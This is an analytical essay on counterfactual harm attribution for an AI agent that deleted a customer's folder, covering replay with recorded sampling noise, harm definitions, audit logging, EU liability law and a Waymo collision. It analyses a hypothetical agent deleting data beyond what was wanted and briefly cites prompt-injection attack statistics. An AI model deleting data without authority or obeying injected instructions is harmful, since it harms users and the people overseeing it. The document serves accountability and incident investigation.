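Many test environments instead record the tool results that the agent received and, during a re-run, return the recorded result whenever the agent sends the same query. This fails when the agent sends a new query. Suppose that on the night of the incident the agent only listed the folder's files, but with the warning it would first have asked who opened the folder last. The record contains the list of files but no answer to that question. In the equations, a recorded result is the value of f_S for one action in one state, and the new query is a different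 input. If the software returns an error for the new query, the agent reads a message that the real system would not have sent, and the rest of the run depends on that message.

An old result can also be wrong when the agent repeats an old query. Once the agent has archived the folder, an earlier listing no longer describes the storage. In *CausalSim*, Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022) found a subtler form of this error in video streaming. Engineers often test a new rule for choosing video quality by replaying recorded network speeds, which assumes that the speeds would have been the same under the new rule. But a connection takes time to reach full speed, so a player that requests smaller pieces of video may record a lower speed on the same line.

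The error can reverse a comparison between two rules. Ordinary replay predicted that video would stall 1.34 times as often under an improved version of one rule as under a rival. When Alomar and colleagues deployed the improved rule to real viewers, video stalled only 0.7 times as often. Their method, which had guided the improvement, infers the condition of the network from a randomized trial and then predicts the speed the new rule would have achieved. They could check its predictions only for groups of viewers, because nobody knows what a particular viewer would have seen under another rule.

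If a sandbox can restore a full snapshot, no replies are missing, because the real tools can answer the new query. The snapshot must include the position in any random stream, as the experiment with randomly failing tools showed. Investigators can then try both actions from the same starting point.

A live service rarely allows this. Other customers have changed its contents since the incident, and nobody can undo all those changes. Archiving a similar folder today adds one more case to the estimated loss rate, but under today's conditions. On using such probabilities to decide what to do next, Tian and Pearl consider it reasonable to treat a patient's susceptibility to a drug as constant between observation and treatment. They consider it less reasonable to assume constancy in an economy, where outside shocks and other people's actions keep changing the conditions. A busy storage service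 is probably more like the economy.

The owner is the hardest part of the environment to replay. The investigators can ask the owner the agent's question now, but the owner already knows that the data are gone. Earlier replies to similar questions are better evidence, because they show how often this owner answers in time and how often the owner says to keep the folder. These are still only rates, so the investigators can say only what the owner would probably have replied.

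## Combining the two halves into a harm verdict

The customer wants to know whether the agent harmed them, and the operator wants to know whether the missing warning was responsible. Answering either question requires a re-run of the agent, an estimate of how the storage system would have responded, and a definition of harm.

### Harm compared with a default

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a common view in philosophy, that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Their formula compares the actual outcome y with each outcome y* that might have followed a default action:

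harm = the sum over all y* of P(y* under the default, given what happened) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

U measures how good an outcome is for the person. The probability is counterfactual, so it is conditioned on what the actual case reveals about the noise. The maximum ensures that only outcomes better than the actual one count towards the harm, and a mirror-image formula gives the benefit.

If U is 1 when the customer keeps the data and 0 when the data are lost, the harm of the deletion is the probability of necessity. If archiving is the default, and data are lost 60 percent of the time after deletion and 40 percent of the time after archiving, that probability lies between one third and 1.

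The result depends heavily on the default. Suppose the default is to leave the folder alone, and untouched folders lose their data 1 percent of the time. Then, by the same bounds, the harm is at least 0.98. If the operator's rule was to delete unused folders, the default is deletion and the harm is zero, because the actual action and the default are the same.

Richens and colleagues leave this choice to whoever asks the question. They compare a bystander who has no duty of care with a doctor whose clinical guidelines call for treatment, when neither treats a dying patient. The bystander's natural default is no treatment, so the bystander only fails to help, whereas the doctor, whose default is treatment, does harm. A replay can show what the agent would have done with the warning, and investigators may decide to use that action as the default. But the replay gives them no reason to prefer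 it to leaving the folder alone.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of welfare instead of a default action. An event harms someone if it leaves them below that level and if the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. They object to using a default action because a doctor who follows the guidelines can still harm a patient who has a rare allergic reaction, even though following the guidelines is the obvious default. Richens and colleagues reply that asking whether the patient was harmed in such a case implies a comparison with no treatment.

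The two accounts also use different tests of causation. Suppose a cleanup script would have deleted the folder an hour later if the agent had not. The customer would have lost the data anyway, so the formula above gives zero harm. Beckers and colleagues allow investigators to hold fixed the fact that the script never deleted this folder, and the agent's deletion then counts as harmful. Richens and colleagues can get the same result by leaving out effects that run through the script, but Beckers and colleagues think this gives the analyst too much freedom to choose which effects to omit. The incident has no such script, so the simpler formula is enough.

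### Changing the action or the input

Which half of the model matters depends on what the question changes. The question "Would the data have survived if the agent had archived the folder?" specifies the action, so only the environment's response is uncertain. A replay helps only if the run would have continued after that action, because it can then show what the agent would have done next, such as emptying the archive.

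"Would the warning have prevented the loss?" changes the agent's input and so involves both halves. The warning could have saved the data only by changing the agent's action, and only if the new action would have spared the data. Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019), in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, prove the general version for chains of yes-or-no variables in which each variable affects only the next. The first variable affects the last only if every link in between works. When the noise at each link is independent of the others, the probabilities multiply:

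P(the warning would have prevented the loss) = P(the agent would not have deleted) × P(its new action would have kept the data)

Both factors are probabilities given what happened that night. Suppose that asking the owner leads to a loss in 40 percent of cases, as archiving does, because some owners reply too late or approve the deletion by mistake. The second factor is then between one third and 1 for either alternative. The first depends on what the investigators know about the agent:

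| What investigators know | Agent would not have deleted | Warning would have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Replay returns "delete" | 0 | 0 |
| Replay returns "archive" or "ask" | 1 | 0.33 to 1 |
| Gumbel-max sampler, noise not recorded | 0.4 | 0.13 to 0.40 |
| Action probabilities only, sampler unknown | 0.4 to 1 | 0.13 to 1 |

If the replay returns "delete", the answer is no, provided the warning reached only the agent. The replay with the stored Gumbel numbers returned "ask", so the answer lies between one third and 1.

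If the operator did not keep the noise but the sampler is known to be Gumbel-max, the probability that the agent would still have deleted is 0.6. The first factor is therefore 0.4. The second factor lies between 1/3 and 1, so the product lies between 0.13 and 0.40. If investigators know only the action probabilities, the probability that the agent would still have deleted could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6. The first factor then lies between 0.4 and 1, and the product between 0.13 and 1.

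### Why a replay can widen the range

Before the replay, investigators who know the sampler have a range of 0.13 to 0.40. After the replay returns "ask", their range is 0.33 to 1, two and a half times as wide. They seem to know less than before, although they have learned exactly what the agent would have done.

The earlier range is an average over the two possible replay results. With probability 0.6 the replay returns "delete" and the answer is exactly zero. With probability 0.4 it returns another action and the answer lies between one third and 1. Averaging the lower and upper ends gives a range from 0.13 to 0.40. The range was narrow because it mostly covered cases where the storage system's response to a different action would not have mattered, but the replay shows that the response does matter in this case.

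The replay changes the conclusion as well as the width. Before the replay, every model that fitted the evidence made it more likely than not that the customer would have lost the data even with the warning. Afterwards, at least one model that fits the evidence makes it certain that the warning would have prevented the loss.

*The Probability of Causation* (2017) has a similar example, about whether an exposure caused a response in a woman called Ann. The overall rates put the probability between 0.6 and 1. Data on how an intermediate step works in other people narrow the range to between 0.60 and 0.76, even though nobody observed that step in Ann. The upper limit falls because either link might have failed in her case. For the same reason, knowing the sampler but not the noise lowers the upper limit in the incident from 1 to 0.40.

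Dawid and colleagues also find that when investigators observe the intermediate steps, unfavourable observations can reduce the probability of causation to exactly zero, but even favourable observations at every step generally cannot raise it to 1. A replay has the same asymmetry, since a result of "delete" rules out the warning as a remedy, while "ask" leaves the second link uncertain. But a replay is better evidence about the first link than an observation is, because the log shows only that the agent deleted the folder, while the replay shows whether it would have done so with the warning.

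### When the two noises are linked

Multiplying the two factors requires assuming that, once the agent's action is known, the agent's noise provides no further information about the environment's noise. Richens and colleagues make the stronger assumption that all the noise terms in their models are independent. Under either assumption, investigators can infer the agent's noise from the deletion alone, because the loss that followed provides no further information about it.

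Server load can make this assumption false. On some servers, the sampling rule depends on the other requests in the batch, and load can also delay backups. Suppose the server uses Gumbel-max on busy nights. On quiet nights, it uses the inverse-transform rule that first sorts the actions by probability. Without the warning, the agent deletes half the time under either rule, so a deletion is not evidence about the load. If the agent deleted without the warning, the probability that it would have done something else with the warning is 0.4 on a busy night and 1 on a quiet one. If half of all nights are busy, the average is 0.7.

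Now suppose that deletion destroys the data 90 percent of the time on busy nights and 30 percent on quiet ones, which is still 60 percent overall. The loss is then evidence that the night was busy, and raises the probability of that from 0.5 to 0.75. The probability that the agent would have acted differently falls from 0.7 to 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.55, so investigators who ignored the loss would overstate this probability.

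A replay with the recorded noise and the right sampling rule avoids this error in the agent's half because it leaves nothing to infer. The environment's half still needs loss rates from nights with the same load. If archiving loses 60 percent of folders on busy nights and 20 percent on quiet ones, and the log shows that the night was busy, the probability of necessity lies between 0.33 and 0.44. In this example, a record of the load is more useful than any further analysis of the agent.

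If nobody knows how the two noises are linked, the Gumbel-max range of 0.13 to 0.40 widens to between 0 and 0.67, even if the loss rates of 0.6 and 0.4 hold on nights when the agent deletes. Of 100 such nights, 60 end in a loss, and the warning would have changed the agent's action on 40. In the best case, all 40 are among the 60 and the new action always saves the data, so the probability is 40/60, or 0.67. In the worst case, the action changes only on nights when changing it would not have helped, so the probability is 0.

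### Changing the model

An operator might also ask whether a newer model would have prevented the loss. The answer again depends on both halves. A replay can run the new model on the old context and noise, but someone has to justify reusing that noise.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues describe runs of several models on the same noise as possible worlds that differ only in the model. This description needs little defence in a benchmark test, because the evaluator can choose the sampler. An investigator must instead work out which random numbers the new model would have received that night. Those numbers could change if the new model had a different vocabulary or wrote a longer explanation before acting.

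Suppose the newer model, without the warning, asks, archives and deletes with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the same as the old model with the warning. If the same Gumbel numbers would have applied to the action but nobody recorded them, the upgrade would have prevented the loss with probability between 0.13 and 0.40. If the new model would have drawn unrelated numbers, it would have avoided deletion with probability 0.7, and the range becomes 0.23 to 0.70. Under either assumption, the new model loses four fewer folders per 100 runs on average, so an operator can decide whether to upgrade without settling which assumption is right.

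### One event and the average

The average effect of the warning is just as easy to calculate. Without it, the agent deletes in 50 of 100 runs, giving 50 × 0.6 + 50 × 0.4 = 50 losses. With it, the agent deletes in 30 runs, giving 30 × 0.6 + 70 × 0.4 = 46 losses. Omitting the warning therefore adds four lost folders per 100 runs. This calculation uses only frequencies from fresh runs and storage tests, so it needs no replay and does not depend on the sampling rule.

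In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) distinguish interventionist harm from counterfactual harm. Interventionist harm is defined by comparing averages, and they call it interventionist because experiments can measure it. Counterfactual harm occurs when a particular patient would have done better under the other treatment.

Richens and colleagues argue that averages leave out harm, which doctors care about. In their example, half the patients with a disease die without treatment. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Eighty percent survive under either treatment. The first harms nobody, but half of the patients killed by the second, or 10 percent of all patients, would have recovered on their own. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for expected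 harm when choosing between actions, which favors the first treatment.

They also prove that the average advantage of an action over the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. In 100 runs, the warning reduces the number of deletions by 20. Replacing these 20 deletions with asking or archiving prevents between 4 and 12 losses and causes between 0 and 8, depending on how the storage system's failures overlap. The difference is always 4, which is enough for a decision based on the average, but giving harm extra weight also requires knowing how many losses the replacement causes.

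Sarvet and Stensrud doubt that the extra weight reflects medical practice. When trials show that two treatments are equally good, the standard of care allows a doctor to use either, although some patients would have done better with the other. They also show that someone who counts harm done and help withheld equally can choose a treatment from experiments alone, even if they think in counterfactual terms. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), they respond to criticism from Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl by arguing that both approaches lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. Repairing the warning seems uncontroversial, because it reduces losses on average and few people would count asking the owner as a harmful intervention. The single-event verdict matters mainly to the customer and to anyone deciding who should be held responsible for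 this loss.

### Blame for an unlucky draw

Even without the warning, half of all draws would have led the agent to ask or archive. The developer chose the probabilities by selecting the model, setting the temperature and giving the agent permission to delete, although it could also say that the customer was unlucky.

Philosophers discuss such cases as moral luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes two otherwise careful drivers who forget to have their brakes checked. Both sets of brakes fail, but only one driver finds a child in the road. People tend to blame that driver more, although many also believe that nobody should be judged for what they cannot control. Two developers who release the same faulty agent with different seeds are in the same position.

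The philosopher Michael Zimmerman separates what people are to blame for from how much they are to blame. On that view, only one developer is responsible for a lost folder, but both may be equally blameworthy. Lewis raises the same problem about criminal attempts in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*. Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy with equal malice and effort. Lewis finds it hard to see why the law should be lenient to someone who put a victim at risk and failed only by luck.

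Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, offer a measure that leaves the draw out entirely. It takes the probability of the bad outcome under the chosen action, as judged beforehand, and subtracts the probability under an alternative. If the alternative is more costly, the result is multiplied by

(N − extra cost) / N

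where a larger N gives cost less weight. Suppose the developer could have required the owner's approval for every deletion, and that this would have reduced the loss rate from 46 to 40 percent in ordinary operation with warnings in place. The developer's degree of blameworthiness for a loss is then at most 0.06 per run. If approval has an extra cost of 2 and N is 10, it falls to 0.048. These figures are the same whether a particular run ends in a deletion or a message to the owner.

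This seems the right way to treat the draw, since the developer decided how much risk to accept and the sampler only implemented that decision. A developer who took every reasonable precaution against a very small risk may deserve no blame, but that is because of the precautions and the small risk, not the seed. By the same reasoning, a developer whose careless agent happened to ask the owner deserves no credit for the lucky draw.

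A replay that returns "delete" does not clear the developer either. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) discusses two assassins who shoot a victim through the heart at the same instant. Neither could have prevented the death by not shooting, yet both are responsible for it. On this account, responsibility requires that the agent's action caused the outcome and that the agent believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. Beckers also counts an action as under an AI system's control if it results from the correct operation of the system's program. By that standard, an unlikely token from a working sampler is as much the agent's own action as a likely one.

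Developers can also shift responsibility between themselves, their users and the AI when they decide how much supervision they and their users must provide, as *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) points out. An owner who ignores a request for approval carries some responsibility for what follows, which they would not carry if they had never received the request.

Luck is a weak excuse for a widely used agent. Suppose a better agent deletes a protected folder only once in 10,000 runs, and customers run it 100,000 times. If the random draws are independent, the chance of at least one deletion is over 99.99 percent, and the expected number is ten. The developer could have predicted that some customers would be affected, even though the draws largely determine which ones.

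Developers can also estimate such risks before release, even when a behaviour never appears in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability that each test query produces a harmful output, then extrapolate from the ten highest values to a much larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts depend on the test queries resembling those the model will receive in use. For example, tests in which the agent received every warning would not have shown how often it deletes folders when the warning is missing.

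## Evidence after an incident: attribution tools, records and legal tests

Investigators usually start with the failed agent's transcript, which contains the prompts, the model's text, the tool calls and their results. Most then read it, or have a language model read it, to look for the step that caused the failure.

### Reading the transcript

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests this method on failed runs by teams of agents. It defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction alone would have turned the failure into a success. Du and Chen (2026) report in *Audita* that the best judging methods named the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2 percent. Because the definition is counterfactual, a judge that only reads the record has to guess what would have happened after the correction.

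Newer systems score higher, but on different questions. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran et al., 2026) describes a system that answers questions such as which policy an action rested on or where an agent got a reservation number. It finds the right source in 64.5 percent of cases, compared with 60.4 percent for the best frontier model tested. These scores don't show progress on Who&When, because the task is different and the correct answers come from annotated transcripts. The researchers did not remove the source to see whether the agent would have acted differently.

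Pakhomov and Nijkamp show how a pattern in transcripts can mislead. In a collection of attacks on agents, they found that 84.9 percent of the successful ones had delivered the harmful instruction in a response from an online service. This doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous, because 84.6 percent of the labelled test tasks delivered the instruction the same way. After adjustment for the type of attack, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't establish a difference in either direction.

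A transcript can also leave out the cause of a failure. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, studied 47,828 commands from real sessions with two coding agents. Each command passes through several pieces of software before it runs, and any of them can change it. Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12 percent of the commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text. In 81 percent of the cases where the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran with no reported error. Judges that read the transcripts blamed the language model for 95.1 percent of the failures, although the software in between had caused more than half of them.

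This is a problem for replay too. Suppose the storage agent had written a command to delete one empty subfolder, and a mishandled backslash had turned it into a command to delete the whole folder. A perfect replay of the model would reproduce the harmless command, with or without the warning. To find such faults, Yang and colleagues replace the receiving program with one that reports what it receives without executing it. They then re-run the recorded session with only the suspected link repaired. On a path with two faulty links, 38 of the 69 failures it caused appeared only after they repaired the first link.

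### Re-running from a chosen step

*Causal Agent Replay*, released in June 2026, tests steps by changing them. It keeps the recorded run up to a chosen step, makes one change there, and lets the agent continue many times. It offers five kinds of change:

- redraw the agent's action from the same model
- force a particular action, such as archiving the folder
- replace a tool result, such as the list of files
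- edit the context, for example by adding the warning
- use a different model from that step onward

Finding the decisive step relies on redrawing the agent's actions. If a new draw at one step often turns a failed run into a successful one, the outcome depends on that step or on something after it. This doesn't show which, because the agent also redraws every later action.

Suppose the storage agent lists the files, decides what to do, sends the command and writes a log entry, and the command always carries out the decision. Redrawing the decision avoids the deletion in half of the re-runs. Redrawing the file listing does the same, because the agent then makes a new decision. The listing looks as important as the decision, even if the listing had no influence on what the agent decided.

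The paper's solution is a point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval excluding zero. In the example, redrawing the command or the log entry changes nothing, so the rule correctly selects the decision. It also found the decisive middle step in an artificial three-step model.

The rule is less convincing when an agent commits gradually. If the agent had a 2 percent chance of changing its mind while sending the command, 20 re-runs would probably miss this, so the rule would select the decision. A thousand re-runs would detect it, so the rule would select the command, even though redrawing the decision rescues the run about 25 times as often.

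When a failure needs two mistakes, the tool estimates Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a joint result among contributors. It fixes the steps one at a time at their recorded values, in every order, and averages how much each one raises the probability of failure.

In the paper's test, a run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong, and their total effect is 0.91. That matches a model in which each step goes wrong 30 percent of the time when redrawn, since 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. Holding one step fixed raises the probability of failure from 0.09 to 0.3 if it is fixed first, and from 0.3 to 1 if the other step is already fixed. These increases of 0.21 and 0.7 average 0.455, close to the tool's estimates of 0.44 and 0.45. Redrawing single steps would instead give effects of 0.91 for the earlier step and 0.7 for the later one, which add up to far more than the total.

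These calculations all compare distributions, so they can't show what the warning would have changed that night. Showing that would require the branches to share the original noise. *Causal Agent Replay* leaves this as a future refinement because the noise is hard to align once the contexts diverge. The demonstrations also use simulated tools, so they don't show how a real storage system would have responded.

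### An executed counterfactual and a measured replay rate

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard for claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. Investigators should restore the agent and its environment to a point before the failure, change only the suspected cause, and run the agent forward. They should also report how often unchanged re-runs match the original. An estimator can replace the re-run if researchers have validated it against cases that were re-run.

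The replay rate matters because restored copies can match one another and still be wrong, as happened with the snapshots that lost their random stream. Pakhomov and Nijkamp listed several methods that execute counterfactuals, including *Causal Agent Replay*, and found none that reported the rate needed to support its conclusions. *Causal Agent Replay* comes closest because it calls for an action-match rate, but it gives no figure.

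They describe four kinds of change to a history. Investigators can repair an error, attribute the same words to a different speaker, substitute neutral text of the same length, or insert an error. In an experiment they cite, moving a false claim from the model's own reasoning to a user, a tool or a memory raised the rate at which models explicitly corrected it by 23 to 93 percentage points.

In the storage incident, restoring the warning repairs an error. Neutral text of the same length is a useful control, because any added text can shift the noise or slightly change the probabilities. If a notice about office hours also led the agent to ask the owner, the investigators could not attribute the agent's question to what the warning said.

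Replay is harder when the error has already changed the world. Suppose the agent had moved half the files before the point where the investigators restore it. If they add the warning to its history there, the agent has the warning but faces a half-emptied folder, a situation that might never have arisen if it had really been warned. The investigators would have to go back to before the first move, or restore both the history and the folder.

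This standard is demanding. A developer looking for a bug may not need it, but it is more reasonable when someone has to pay for the loss. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's two measurements illustrate the problems but do not apply the full standard to a failed agent.

### What ordinary records leave out

Running such a test depends on what the operator saved. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue that ordinary traces record prompts and tool calls but miss what happens when software moves information between the agent's context, its memory and the outside world. A replay study they cite found that agent logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps.

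Compressing a long context is a common way to lose information. In one test suite, compression kept on average only 17 percent of the restrictions users had set. Compression could also have removed the warning in the storage incident, even if the software had loaded it.

The saved context may not be the model's whole input. Servers keep intermediate results for text they have already processed to avoid repeating the work. After an agent cancelled part of a run, leftover results changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, although the cancelled text was no longer in the request. Re-running that request on a clean server would give the wrong probabilities.

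Shah and Kathrotia propose a record for every transfer, containing fingerprints of its input and output. Each record also includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so later alterations are detectable. In the incident, these records could show when the warning disappeared. They also identify the environment's snapshot and, where the server reveals them, its stored results. The format has no field for the generator state or the batch, so it is better suited to finding the fault than to replaying the token draw.

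### What European law would preserve

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The EU has postponed the recording obligation, which Du and Chen describe as in force, through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. That law entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

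The postponement covers the sections that contain the logging rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. An agent that tidies storage would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and its listed start date is August 2, 2026. Article 73 is not among the postponed provisions, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk are, so it is unclear how much the reporting duty can achieve before December 2027. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting template.

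According to the law firm Freshfields, a provider must generally report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The deadline is 10 days if someone died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Until the provider informs the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

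Running a copy of the agent with the warning added should comply with this rule, because it leaves the original unchanged. Repairing the live software first could destroy evidence of how the warning went missing. But the rule cannot preserve data the server never saved. A generator state may exist for only milliseconds, and the batch changes as other requests arrive and finish. An event log could record the deletion and its time without recording the generator state or the batch.

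The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It lets a court order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court must presume the product was defective. If a defect is established and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, the court must presume the defect caused the damage. The court can also presume a defect or causal link that is likely but excessively difficult for the claimant to prove because of technical complexity. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

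The directive could therefore help a consumer whose folder disappeared, although it excludes data used for professional purposes. It might give investigators access to stored weights and seeds, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. Defendants only have to disclose evidence they have, so the directive creates no general duty to save the noise used in every response.

### Who runs the replay

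Often only the operator or the model's provider can run an exact replay, and both have an interest in the result, so an outsider needs evidence that the replay used the original noise. Suppose a dishonest operator wants to show that the warning would have made no difference. When the action is a single token, the agent deletes the folder both with and without the warning for 30 percent of seeds. The operator could expect to find such a seed after three or four attempts and pass it off as the original.

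A matching seed is much harder to find by chance for a long response. If a response has 200 tokens with a typical probability of 0.8 each, a random seed reproduces the whole text with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible 64-bit seeds, so on average fewer than one would match by chance. A seed that reproduces the full response is therefore strong evidence that it was the one used. A list of Gumbel numbers does not provide such evidence, because hindsight sampling can generate numbers that fit any text, and the operator could repeat the sampling until it gave a convenient counterfactual.

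Operators can prevent this by committing to a seed before the run, which means publishing a cryptographic hash of it, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the seed. After an incident, the operator reveals the seed, and anyone can check that it matches the hash. To stop the operator from selecting seeds in advance, the customer can contribute a random number that the program combines with the operator's seed. The operator should also commit to the weights, the sampler and the settings, since changing any of them could change the answer.

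A commitment fixes what the operator claims to have used, but the server might have used something else. An independent laboratory with access to the weights can test this by reproducing the original response before adding the warning. If the weights must stay secret, the operator can instead use verifiable inference. This means supplying a cryptographic proof that the committed model produced the stated output, or using secure hardware that signs a statement about the program it ran. Producing a proof usually takes far more computation than running the model, and the hardware requires trust in its manufacturer. Either method would have to cover both the original run and the run with the warning.

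Du and Chen's system, Audita, applies some of these ideas to groups of agents and robots. Each participant signs its messages, and Audita seals them in a record that the operator, insurer and regulator can check. If messages are missing, Audita widens the range of possible responsibility instead of clearing whoever deleted them. When it identifies a cause, it re-runs the incident without that cause and issues a receipt if the risk of harm falls by a set amount.

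The receipts are exact only if the weights are fixed, the environment has a seed, and replays run one at a time on an otherwise idle server. Du and Chen say that processing requests together can make replays inexact even in batch-invariant modes, although other researchers' tests of those modes produced identical outputs. An operator should therefore measure the replay rate on its own server. For hosted models, Audita instead repeats the run and reports a confidence interval. Its signatures establish only who wrote a message, so an operator could still sign a false account of the seed.

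### But-for causation and the ranges

Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test, asking whether the harm would have occurred without the defendant's conduct. In most civil cases in the United States and England, the claimant must show that the probability of causation is above one half. If the alleged fault is the missing warning, the relevant probability is that the warning would have prevented the loss.

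A replay that returns "delete" defeats the claim, because this probability is then zero. The claim also fails if investigators know only that the sampler was Gumbel-max, because the whole range of 0.13 to 0.40 is below one half. After a replay returns "ask", the range of 0.33 to 1 includes one half, so the result depends on who has the burden of proof. A customer with that burden would probably lose without better evidence about the storage system. If the law presumes causation, the operator would probably lose, because it can't show that the probability is below one half.

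If the agent would otherwise have archived the folder, the lower end of the range exceeds one half only when deletion loses data more than twice as often as archiving. A similar rule appears in court cases about toxic substances, where claimants try to show that exposure more than doubled the risk. With loss rates of 0.6 for deletion and 0.4 for archiving, the customer doesn't meet this threshold. But a smaller increase in risk doesn't prove that the cause was probably irrelevant, since the upper end of the range is still 1.

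The missing noise also affects who gets compensation. If 1,000 customers lost data in the same circumstances and the sampler was known to be Gumbel-max, the warning would have prevented between about 130 and 400 of the losses. A court that relied on this range would reject all 1,000 claims, because the probability that the warning would have prevented any given loss is at most 0.40. Replays would identify the roughly 400 customers whose agents would have acted differently, and their claims would depend on the storage system.

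Operators may therefore prefer to document the sampler and discard the noise. The documentation keeps the probability below one half, while saving the noise exposes them to the 40 percent of cases in which the replay favours the customer. A duty to save seeds for risky actions would remove this incentive, but a disclosure rule that covers only existing evidence doesn't.

The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough, as in the case of the two assassins. It would also fail if two programs each sent a command to delete the folder. Some lawyers instead use the NESS test, in which they ask whether each cause was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Du and Chen prove that Audita's method agrees with this test in the kinds of incident they study.

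Audita gives each of the two programs a responsibility of one half. But when a failure requires two mistakes together, each is a but-for cause and has a responsibility of 1. Shapley values would divide responsibility equally in both situations. A court should therefore not treat a score of one half from one tool as equivalent to the same score from another, and neither score is the probability that the legal standard requires.

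Audita also reports duty, breach, causation and harm separately. This suits the storage case because leaving out the warning may breach the operator's duty even if a replay shows that the agent would have deleted the folder anyway.

### A modelled driver in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the child suddenly came out from behind a tall SUV and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. In its defence, the company offered a counterfactual from its model, in which a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

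*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, confirms part of this account, including that the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked. The child reported minor injuries. The report does not give an impact speed, assess the modelled driver or determine the probable cause.

Waymo's announcement does not name the model. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, links the claim to Waymo's NIEON model, which represents a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. In 2022, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used NIEON in simulations of 16 dangerous situations from reconstructed fatal crashes, reported in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. The Waymo software avoided 12 collisions and the modelled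 human avoided 10.

In that study, the modelled human behaves as the Waymo car did until the danger appears, including driving at the same speed. This isolates how well each driver reacts, but it assumes a human would have approached in the same way. Koopman objects that a careful driver would have expected children to appear during school drop-off and would already have been more cautious. He also told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that such a driver might have taken another route.

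A rough calculation shows how much approach speed matters. With constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the braking distance. In Waymo's figures, the modelled human slows from 17 mph to 14 mph before impact, so the square of the speed falls by 17² − 14² = 93. If the child had appeared at the same distance, a driver approaching at 10 mph with the same reaction time and braking would have hit the child at no more than √(100 − 93) ≈ 2.6 mph.

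The same calculation applies to the robotaxi. Its braking reduced the square of its speed by at least 17² − 6² = 253, which is more than 15². If it had approached at 15 mph, it would have stopped before reaching the child. The speed limit was 15 mph in a school zone that ended about 40 feet before the crash site, but 25 mph at the site.

These estimates assume that the child's movements and the distance stay fixed. A slower car would have been somewhere else when the child got out, and the child might have waited or crossed at a different moment. Waymo can re-run its own software on the recorded sensor data and calculate the braking with some confidence, but it has no recording of how the child would have responded to a different approach. It also has no stored policy or noise for the hypothetical human driver. The 14 mph figure is based on a model's reaction from an assumed starting speed.

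Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, including what the child was doing before coming into view. The video would help outsiders judge how much warning a careful driver would have had. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car used appropriate caution given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. Comparing reaction times cannot answer that question when both drivers start at the same speed.

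In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a newer model, ReD, which can slow down in anticipation of danger as well as react to it. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) presents the research behind the model, which Waymo carried out with Delft University of Technology. Waymo has made the research code available for non-commercial use, so outsiders can test the model. The announcement gives no new result for the Santa Monica collision. ReD could replace the borrowed approach speed with its own, but investigators would still have to decide whether its caution matches what they should expect from a careful driver outside a school.
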